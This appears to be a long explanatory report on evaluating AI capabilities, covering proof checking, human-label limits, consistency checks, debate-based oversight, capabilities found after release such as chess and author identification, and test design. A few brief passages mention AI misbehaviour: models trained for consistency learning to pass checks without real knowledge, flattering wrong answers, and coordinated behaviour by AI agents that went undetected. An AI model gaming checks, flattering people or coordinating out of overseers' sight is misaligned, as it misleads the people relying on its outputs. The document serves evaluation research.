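First Proof, another project described by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives an idea of how much time this takes. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never published, and recruited 30 experts to judge the resulting 39 proofs. Two or three experts reviewed each proof. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need 1,400 to 2,200 expert reviews. If no reviewer did more than the First Proof experts, that would take more than 500 reviewers, and a model can produce proofs far faster than experts can review them.

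Lean can remove most of the work of checking that a proof is correct, but experts still have to understand the proof. Bloom checked the formal statements and Lean checked all five of Astra's solutions, but he and Adamczewski describe the proofs as not yet properly digested. After what they call a superficial look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. Experts may need much longer to decide whether an argument contains a new idea or a neat combination of old ones.

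Someone also has to check whether a result is new, and Lean can't do that. According to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found other people's solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. The mathematics was correct, and the search was still useful.

Even when a result is new, a model may have had a lot of help. Yao and colleagues sorted their 110 solved problems by what the published material discloses. An AI system supplied the key mathematics in 55, people supplied it with some help from AI in 36, and the material for the other 19 mentions no AI. These labels depend on what people chose to disclose. Alpöge's counterexample is correct whoever thought of it, but an evaluator would need to see his prompts to judge what Claude Fable 5 can do.

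An evaluator who has the full record can test how much an expert's hints contributed by giving them to a weaker model or a graduate student and checking whether either reaches the answer. If the student does, most of the discovery was in the hints. The same test works for a calculator or any other tool.

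## Tests where no one knows the right answer

A program can check a proof and a laboratory can check a protein's shape, but most judgements have no such test. To find out whether a model can recognise a negative film review or an urgent hospital report, evaluators usually compare its answers with human labels. If 90% of the labels are right, a model that is always right scores only 90%, because it loses a mark wherever the labeller was wrong, while a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

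### Working out accuracy from agreement

Two nurses independently sort reports into urgent and routine, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, agrees with each nurse more often than that:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

So the model's higher accuracy shows up in the agreement rates, even if nobody knows which reports were urgent. We can also work backwards from agreement rates to accuracy. If two equally accurate nurses agree 82% of the time, their accuracy a satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82, so a is 90% (or 10%, if both are usually wrong). If a is 90% and the model agrees with each nurse 86% of the time, its accuracy m satisfies 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.86, so m is 95%.

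People's mistakes are rarely independent, though, since a badly written report confuses everyone. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) therefore uses two weaker assumptions, which give limits instead of exact values.

They first assume that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. Two annotators must then agree at least as often as independent ones would both be right, so

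average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of annotators).

For the nurses, the limit is √0.82, or 90.6%. (The strict version also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit when there are few annotators.)

The other assumption is that where the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. In that case

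agreement between the model and the human labels ≤ the model's accuracy.

An ordinary benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match the labels. On correctly labeled questions, this equals the model's accuracy. If the model answers mislabeled questions correctly more often than it repeats the labels' mistakes, the score understates its overall accuracy.

If the lower limit for the model is above the upper limit for people, the model is better than the average annotator. The model's 86% agreement with a single nurse is too low to show this, because the nurses' upper limit is 90.6%. But a majority vote of three such nurses is right 97.2% of the time, and the model's 92.5% agreement with that vote is high enough.

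Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the answers. Ten paid annotators had to pick the most common colour or shape among 20 to 40 objects, and both assumptions held.

They then applied the method to published results. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs that people labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The limit for the average annotator was 87.9%, and a model called SemBERT agreed with the labels 91.9% of the time. With 10,000 test items, the confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator was 99.99%. A model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative had a similar margin, scoring 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 62%. When the task was to sort the reviews into five grades, the best model scored 59.1% against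 a limit of 66.0%, so the method could not show whether the model or the average annotator was better.

### When the model has learned people's mistakes

A model trained on human labels can be more accurate than the people who wrote them, because it averages out their random mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions did better than the experts. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most of the labellers share, so the model will learn that mistake too.

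Suppose 80% of the hospital's reports are straightforward and every nurse sorts them correctly. The other 20% contain a new term that most nurses misunderstand, so each nurse gets only 40% of them right. The average nurse is right 88% of the time. Two nurses agree on 90.4% of the reports, so the upper limit on nurses' accuracy is 95.1%.

A model trained on the majority vote of a large group of nurses learns the misunderstanding and agrees with the vote almost 100% of the time. It is right only 80% of the time, eight percentage points below the average nurse, yet the method would certify it as better than the average nurse. The assumption about the annotators holds in this example, but the assumption about the model fails because the model is wrong exactly where the vote is wrong.

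More labels from the same nurses wouldn't expose the problem, because every agreement rate would be the same if the majority had been right about the new term and the minority wrong. In that case, the model would be 100% accurate and the average nurse 92%. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about those reports.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers, where possible, to check the assumptions. The hospital could do this by finding out what happened to a hundred of the patients. Where no correct answers exist, nobody can test the assumption about the model, and training on human labels could easily cause a model to violate it.

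### Contradictions between answers

Another approach, used by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, needs no human labels because it looks for answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

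In general, a check links a relation P between questions to a relation Q between answers. With f(x) for the model's answer to question x, the rule is:

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) must hold.

A person has to be able to verify both relations but doesn't have to know the answer to any of the questions.

Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where programs are already superhuman and no person can reliably grade their assessment of each position. Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the rating and counted how often it moved by more than a given amount:

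| Change | Positions | By more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

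Large errors were rare, but some were bad enough to lose a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

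For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models of the time. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrased questions get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as a sprint record, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
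| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rates in the last row look worse partly because of the scoring. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between two products of probabilities, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to reach a score of 0.2. Still, the same scoring applied to both models, and GPT-4 improved much less on this rule than on the others. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large contradictions between paraphrases.

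In one legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects with real criminal records, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. In another test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. The researchers then reworded the fact it had weighted most heavily, without changing the meaning. The prediction flipped in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, but in only 7% of those where it had predicted one.

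These models are old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A model that passes every check may still be wrong, but a single contradiction proves that it made a mistake, even if it is far better than any human at the task.

### A consistent forecaster who knows nothing

Take a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test models on ten rules of probability, and this forecaster satisfies seven of them. An event and its opposite add up to 100%, paraphrases get the same answer, and no event is less likely than something that implies it. The forecaster fails the other three, including the rule for conditional probabilities:

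P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

The left side is 25% and the right side is 50%.

More rules would catch this forecaster, but no set of rules can catch every ignorant one. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to each of two candidates, exactly one of whom must win. If it bets at those odds, someone can sell it a 60-cent bet on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whoever wins. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if it fits some probability distribution.

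This gives evaluators a complete test for contradictions in a model's answers. A standard optimisation method can find the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the answers, and if that profit is zero, the answers contain no contradiction. But Andrews stresses that the distribution behind the answers can still be terrible. For example, a forecaster who gives each of 20 horses a 5% chance of winning, and works out every other probability from that, will pass the test even if they know nothing about the horses.

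A consistency check detects only the disagreement between a model's answers, not the error they share. *Probability Contracts* (2026) can measure both because it uses questions whose exact probabilities a computer can work out by listing all the possibilities.

### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

A consistent forecaster can be ignorant in theory, but consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy in practice. If so, evaluators could compare forecasters immediately instead of waiting years for events to happen. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models, some of them with more than one prompt, on questions whose outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data. They measured how closely each kind of contradiction went with a worse (that is, higher) Brier score. These are some of the correlations:

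| Rule | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as above | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on the chance of "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on the chance of "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy fell in exact proportion to the rise in contradictions. On the prediction-site questions, the correlation was closest to 1 for the conditional rule, which the forecaster who always says 50% fails. On the news questions, the correlation for the rule about opposites was negative, so forecasters who broke that rule more tended to be more accurate.

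Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and got 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. A second measure of contradictions correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. However, the sample of forecasters was small and may not represent later models.

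Even a high correlation wouldn't mean that making a model more consistent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found much the same with a newer model, GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question. It was still inconsistent: the chances it gave to an event and its opposite missed 100% by a root-mean-square average of about 22 points. The researchers compared several ways to repair its forecasts on 1,587 questions:

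| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | all |
| Revision by a language model without extra training | +4.0% | all |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Revision by a model trained on forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | 83–86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did less for accuracy than the two that left some in place. An example from Yuan and colleagues helps explain why. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, this repair makes the correct 40% forecast wrong. Knowing which forecast to change requires looking at the evidence. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written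 reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

Training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on the outcomes of events reduced its contradictions by 15% overall, although the model became less consistent about events and their opposites. Training a model directly for consistency is riskier, because it may learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that training signals are more vulnerable to correlated errors the less they depend on independent evidence.

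### Weaker judges with help

A person who can't answer a question may still be able to judge an answer with some help. A receptionist doesn't know whether two drugs are safe together, but might spot a gap in the model's explanation or ask it a revealing question. To find out how well this works, evaluators have to use questions that somebody else can answer.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model knows more about the subject than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, while the experts stay out of the conversation and provide the answers for scoring. Bowman and colleagues tried a version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with questions from MMLU and QuALITY, a test about long passages of text. People who could consult a model did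 better than the model alone or people without it.

Later experiments gave the judges more structured help. In a *debate*, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Debate has a mixed record. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which uses fixed answer keys in place of experts, reports that early trials with human debaters on QuALITY did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against what they already believed.

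*Confirmation bias* (2025) criticises such comparisons because, in earlier experiments that favoured debate, the consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In ordinary use, people ask a model for the answer it thinks best, and a good model is usually right. The paper's own two studies found no overall advantage from giving human judges extra help. It also states that no published test was known in which any such method had beaten a free conversation between a human judge and a modern leading model.

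An accurate model is hard to improve on. Suppose it answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer also scores 90. A more careful judge who corrects five of the ten wrong answers but rejects six of the 90 right ones scores only 89, despite catching half of the model's mistakes.

Judging by their titles, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) seem to reach nearly opposite findings about AI judges, but their set-ups differ in ways that may matter. In the first, the judge checks an answer it can see, whereas some earlier debate experiments had the judge recover facts from a hidden text. In the second, at least some of the AI judges were told to hold a particular belief about the topic and answer from it. They could change their verdict if the arguments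 were strong enough, but a judge that kept its belief may only have been following instructions. Neither result is enough to generalize about AI judges.

### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the answer. Using the same methods on questions no expert can answer means assuming the help works equally well there.

A method that helps school-leavers judge answers at a graduate's level, and graduates at a specialist's level, might also help specialists judge answers beyond their own level. Evaluators could look for a trend by measuring how much the method helps judges of different ability, using the same model and questions. If the benefit shrank as the gap between judge and model grew, it would be rash to rely on the method for a larger gap. A steady benefit would be encouraging, but assuming it would continue at larger gaps would still be an extrapolation.

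Open questions may also differ in kind from questions that an expert can answer. When an expert knows the answer, a debater can usually show the judge evidence for it, such as a passage in a book or a result in a database. An open question may have no such evidence, so the judge has to decide which argument sounds better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting invented claims. An opponent can expose an invented claim, but if both debaters are copies of the same model, neither is likely to challenge a mistake that both make. A judge who relied on them would have the same problem as an evaluator who relied on the nurses' majority vote.

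A more direct test would use questions that no expert can answer yet but that will have answers later, such as forecasting questions or the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured. Judges could give verdicts with and without help, and the evaluator could score both sets once the answers were known. If help made the verdicts more accurate, that would be good evidence that it would do the same for other questions of that kind. It would be much weaker evidence about bail decisions, where refusing bail can prevent anyone from finding out what the suspect would have done.

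## Capabilities found after release

Once a model is released, people try it on far more tasks than any evaluator could write. A hospital pharmacist might paste in a prescription to have it translated and find that the model flags it as forged. This is only one anecdote, and someone would still have to find out whether the model can detect forgeries or guessed correctly by luck.

### Chess from a text predictor

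On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a language model that continues whatever text the user supplies. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported on social media that it played chess at a rating of about 1800 Elo. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points. To play, the user types the moves so far in standard notation, and the model predicts the next one. Slatton had earlier tried and failed to get GPT-4 to play.

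In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tested the claim properly for less than $100. He had the model play 439 games against the chess program Stockfish, weakened to several known levels. The model's rating was 1696 when illegal moves counted as losses, and 1743 when games with illegal moves were excluded. GPT-4 scored 4.5 points in 94 games.

The model made an illegal move in 70 of the 439 games, or 16%, but fewer than ten of these were mistakes about how the pieces move. In 53 of the 70, it had written "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it. It was nearly always playing Black at the time, and Black was clearly losing in 44 of the 48 such positions that Acher analysed, so the output could be counted as either an illegal move or a resignation.

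The model does not seem to have relied only on memorised games. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, which would take most of them far from any published game, and the model played legally in all but two. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the model puzzles from real games, then gave it the same positions preceded by an absurd history of moves. How the pieces got there would hardly matter to a chess player, but the model solved only half as many puzzles with the absurd history. Carlini suggests that the model may treat silly moves as a sign of weak players and predict weak moves to match, or that the odd history may simply confuse it. The model's 1750 rating therefore applies to games that resemble those people play.

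The ability also depends on the format. Acher concluded that training a model for chat makes it worse at chess, though he admitted that GPT-4 might have had different chess data. Willison (2024) later described how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the Instruct model, partly by putting three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o apparently still had some of the skill, but a tester who only chatted with it would have missed this.

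OpenAI had not announced the ability, but people there may have known about it. Acher quotes an employee who put the rating at around 1800 and said he didn't think anything had been published. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, discloses that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all from players rated 1800 or higher. If the Instruct model had similar data, its strength is much easier to explain. Outsiders who discover a capability usually can't tell whether the developer intended it.

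Chess has since become a routine test for language models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a specialised language model outscored current general models from Google and OpenAI by more than 450 and 600 points, respectively.

### Naming the author of a text

A language model may also infer personal details about the person who wrote its prompt. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, made the first comprehensive study of how well models infer personal attributes from text. They found that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave well was an effective defence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026) linked pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real people through a series of summarising, searching and ranking steps.

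Two months later, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could sometimes identify an author without the chain. Her private test for new models was to paste in her own unpublished writing and ask who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the models generally gave flattering wrong answers, but Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a political column. Piper writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

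Piper checked whether the software was passing on her account details, but the result was the same in a private session, on a friend's computer and through the programming interface. A reader suggested that her name may be the model's default guess because she is known for playing this game. Her five texts can't rule that out, because a model that always answered "Kelsey Piper" would get all five right. One of her controls gives the reader's explanation some support. When she tried messages by a friend who publishes little, Claude guessed Piper and another member of the same chat group.

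Testing Claude on other people's writing can settle this. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet and reports that Claude reliably named him too. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. These cases count against the default guess, but they don't show how often Claude can identify a writer, since people it failed to recognise had less reason to write about it.

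A controlled test followed in November. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*). The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, and the model had no web access or list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, a rate no default guess could achieve. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

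The test also explains Piper's failures. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. People with little public writing are fairly safe from being identified this way for now. The models in this study are newer than Opus 4.7, so the results can't show how often Piper's discovery would have worked for other people in April.

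The same study shows that users should repeat tests that models used to fail, because a negative result from 2024 did not predict performance in 2026. Earlier research had dismissed the idea of asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text, and in May 2026 readers mocked the magazine *Granta* for asking Claude this about a prize-winning story. But on the study's test of who wrote the prose, GPT-4o scored 55%, GPT-5.2 scored 75% and Fable 5.2 scored 94%, close to the best specialised detectors.

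### What ordinary people get out of a model

Slatton and Piper were skilled at writing prompts. Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), tested what happens when ordinary people write them. They complained that published demonstrations of GPT-3 used selected tasks, the best available prompts and a lenient reading of the answers.

Researchers recruited volunteers online and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 36 wrote prompts for GPT-3, then read and rated its responses, while the other 34 did the same tasks without it. Each of the four tasks had three versions, and the results include all 432 prompts.

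The researchers compared the whole cost of each way of working. Leaving out the quality of the answer, the time needed for n instances of a task is

without the model: n × G
with the model: D + n × (W + U + V)

G is the time it takes to do one instance of a task by hand. D is the time to devise a prompting method, W the time to write each prompt, U the time to find the answer in the output, and V the time to judge the answer. If doing an instance by hand takes 40 seconds, devising the method takes 60, and each use of the model (W + U + V) takes 30, the model saves time overall only when there are at least seven instances.

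GPT-3 took people longer in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, there was no clear difference. These are the average ratings for usefulness, converted back to the volunteers' scale of 1 to 5:

| Task | With GPT-3 | Unaided | Quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a discount | 2.6 | 3.8 | Unaided |
| Emailing a customer about an investment | 2.6 | 3.5 | Unaided |
| Suggesting a recipe from given ingredients | 3.6 | 3.6 | Unaided |
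| Writing a song for a two-year-old | 3.1 | 3.1 | No clear difference |

People rated their own work, which probably inflated the unaided group's scores. The recipe scores also don't reflect that people only named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote out a full recipe with ingredients that weren't available.

Some of the trouble came from the prompts. In the email task, a third of the prompts left out information the model needed. In the discount task, GPT-3 did badly even on the easiest sums. Moreno Casares and colleagues take this as a sign that it often failed to understand what people wanted, whether or not it could do the arithmetic.

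GPT-3 is old, and these results don't carry over to current models, as the researchers expected. The design is still good because it measures what a model adds for the people who will use it, which neither an expert's best prompt nor a benchmark score can show. It would also be easy to repeat, since the prompts and the unaided answers already exist.

### Reading the records

Volunteers do the tasks that researchers give them, so to learn which tasks people choose, developers analyse records of real conversations, mostly using language models to read them. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each sampled conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used a model to sort a sample of messages into categories fixed in advance. Grouping can reveal an unexpected use.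 Fixed categories are easier to compare from month to month, but a new kind of use may be counted only as "other".

In the OpenAI study, programming made up about 4% of messages, while practical advice, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80%. In the first Anthropic Economic Index, also from 2025, more than a third of Claude conversations were about computing and mathematical work. The studies counted different things, but much of the gap is probably because the companies have different customers. Neither study describes AI use in general.

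Counting only the requests in subjects that benchmarks don't cover would underestimate how much use is untested. A licensing-exam question and a daughter's question about her father's two drugs both count as medicine, but a good score on exam questions is weak evidence that a model can answer the daughter's. A sound estimate would require comparing real requests with test items by what they require of the model as well as by subject.

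When a use is rare, requests wrongly sorted into it can also outnumber the real ones. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 logged requests are about drug combinations. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly adds 2% of the other 9,900 will flag 288 requests, 198 of which are about something else.

Usage records also have gaps. OpenAI's study covered only consumer accounts and left out people who had opted out of letting the company train on their messages. Clio shows analysts only groups above a minimum size, which protects privacy but would hide the first few people to discover a capability. Records of requests also don't show whether the answers were right. People rarely ask for what they assume a model can't do, so an ability can go unused and unrecorded for months.

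### Whether discovery after release comes too late

Real-world use can establish that a behaviour occurs, and it shows which uses matter to people. For a dangerous capability, this evidence may come too late, because other users already have access to the capability by the time someone reports it. The 2020 reviewers wrote on the understanding that they would remain anonymous. They can't withdraw their reviews now, and deleting their other writing from the web would not remove it from models already trained on it. Incidents in 2026 also revealed coordinated behaviour by AI agents that their tests were not designed to look for.

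Developers usually respond to this problem with staged access, in which they give the model to a small group, observe how it is used, and then admit more people. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. It first offered GPT-3 only to approved applicants. SFist reported that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities.

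Early users find things that planners miss. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that the company had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3. The misuse it saw in practice included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in its risk assessments.

A small group of early users can miss rare behaviour for the same reason a short test can. A wide release will bring out more of it, but someone still has to notice it.

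The number of users matters less when someone already knows what to test. Slatton found the chess ability within a few hours because he had already tried chess with GPT-4, and Piper had her unpublished drafts ready. A trial limited to large corporate customers would probably have missed both capabilities. Staged access therefore leads to earlier discovery only if the early users include curious people who are free to try unusual things and report them, and if the developer is willing to hold back the next stage because of what they find. It can't help once anyone can download the model's parameters, because there is no later stage to hold back.

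## Designing a test programme for a general model

A developer preparing to release a model has limited time and expert help for testing, and a hospital considering buying it has far less of both. Neither can try every method, so each has to choose tests that suit the decision it needs to make. The hospital needs to know whether the model sorts reports well enough to be worth the price. The developer may need to know whether the model could help someone break into the hospital's network, and it can learn almost nothing about that from a good score at sorting reports.

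### Matching the design to the purpose

These are reasonable starting points for five common purposes:

| Purpose | What to sample | How hard to elicit | What counts as success | When to stop | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for a fixed use | Real requests, in the mix that users send | As much as the buyer will in practice, and equally for each model | Work good enough for the job | At a preset number of items | Score, margin of error, cost and set-up |
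| Predicting results on new tasks | Items with a wide range of demands; keep some whole tasks back | In the set-up users will have | Predictions match results on the tasks kept back | When more items stop improving the predictions | Prediction errors, and the range of demands in the sample |
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | A few realistic tasks, including the hardest steps | As hard as the most skilled likely attacker | No genuine success by the model | At the first genuine success, or at the end of the planned elicitation | Every method, its cost, the number of attempts and the highest success rate still plausible |
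| Finding unknown capabilities | Varied tasks from several people and models | Lightly at first, then harder on promising leads | A surprising result that recurs on fresh instances | At the end of the budget | Areas searched, leads dropped and share of planted skills found |
| Certifying a superhuman result | Tasks with outcomes that people can check | Up to a stated cost | A verified result better than a named human group's, or new to everyone | After a preset number of attempts | All attempts, including failures, with costs and human help |

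The number of tasks a test needs depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure a model's average performance or the most it can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that only averages need large samples. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should give it fewer tasks and enough resources to get past incidental failures, such as a web page that won't load. The paper also gives a reason to prefer real requests to benchmark items when choosing a product. Anyone who can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark can also train a model on it, so benchmark scores may rise faster than performance on the vague requests people make.

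Measuring success may require more than one number. In Burden's notation, the response to an instance can be a list of scores, for example one for performance and one for safety. The hospital could mark each answer about drugs for accuracy and for the harm it would do if a patient followed it. A model that is right 98% of the time but dangerous when wrong may be a worse choice than one that is right 95% of the time and harmless when wrong.

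### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the hospital compares two models at sorting reports, and model A gets 90% right while model B gets 87%. If each model sorts its own random sample, the hospital needs about 900 reports per model before a three-point lead is twice its standard error. It needs fewer if both models sort the same reports. Say that only A is right on 6% of them, only B on 3%, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. The reports on which both do equally well no longer add noise to the comparison, so about 400 reports are enough.

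The hospital should decide how many reports to use before it starts the test. If it checks the scores after every 80 reports, up to five times, and stops as soon as one model has a statistically significant lead, each check is another chance to pick a false winner. With two equally good models, the risk of a false winner rises from 5% to about 14%.

Exploration has a similar problem because it involves so many tasks. If explorers try 300 tasks that a model can't do, and it has a 2% chance of succeeding by luck on each, they should expect six false discoveries. Retesting each on two fresh instances would almost certainly expose them, provided lucky successes on different instances are independent.

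Each attempt also needs a limit, and published tests set very different ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) collected the limits for several benchmarks. They are expressed in tokens (words or parts of words) or in turns, meaning rounds of acting and seeing the result:

| Benchmark | Typical limit per attempt |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 output tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens |
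| FrontierMath, as run by Epoch AI | 1 million tokens in total, up from 100,000 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50 to 250 turns |

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a proof has failed the test, but it might have finished with a higher limit. Evaluators should report how many failures hit the token limit. If most did, they should rerun some of those items with a higher limit before concluding anything about the model's capabilities.

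### Dividing 1,000 expert hours

Suppose a developer has a new language model and 1,000 hours of experts' time. It wants to know whether the model is better than its main rival at three hospital jobs: sorting reports, summarising notes and answering questions about drugs. Later it wants to know whether the same model could break into a hospital's network without human help, and it has another 1,000 hours for that. It might divide the time like this:

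| Work | Comparing products | Ruling out network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | 700 hours | 200 hours |
| Elicitation | 150 hours | 600 hours |
| Open exploration | 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Checking the results | 50 hours | 50 hours |

For the product comparison, the experts write 175 items for each of the three jobs. At an hour per item, including a second expert's check, that takes 525 hours. The two models produce 1,050 answers, and marking them at ten minutes each takes another 175 hours. If the models differ on about 11% of the items, an observed lead of five points on a job will be about twice its standard error. Detecting a three-point lead would take over twice as many items, so the developer should first check whether a lead that small would matter to any buyer.

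The 150 hours of elicitation give each model 25 hours of work on prompts and tools for each job. The time is split equally because the developer knows its own model better and will be tempted to spend more time on it, which would bias the comparison. The 100 hours of exploration are for testing uses outside the three jobs, since hospital staff won't limit themselves to those jobs. The last 50 hours are for retesting whatever the explorers find.

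For network attacks, the known tasks are 40 realistic break-ins of varying difficulty, each taking five hours. Adding 40 more would take another 200 hours and tighten the limit on the model's success rate, but only for the set-up in which it had already failed. Most of the time should go to improving the set-up by building a harness with the tools an attacker would have, training a version of the model on hacking problems, and reading failed attempts to see what went wrong. Exploration gets a little more time than before because an attacker will pick the easiest way in, which may not be among the 40.

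Some invented probabilities show why elicitation matters so much here. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability. If the model has it, a test with ordinary prompts has a 50% chance of revealing it, and a test after 600 hours of elicitation has a 90% chance. Finding nothing with ordinary prompts should lower the developer's estimate only to about 11%:

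0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Finding nothing after the full elicitation should lower it to about 2%. Repeating the ordinary test wouldn't achieve this, because whatever hid the capability the first time would probably hide it again.

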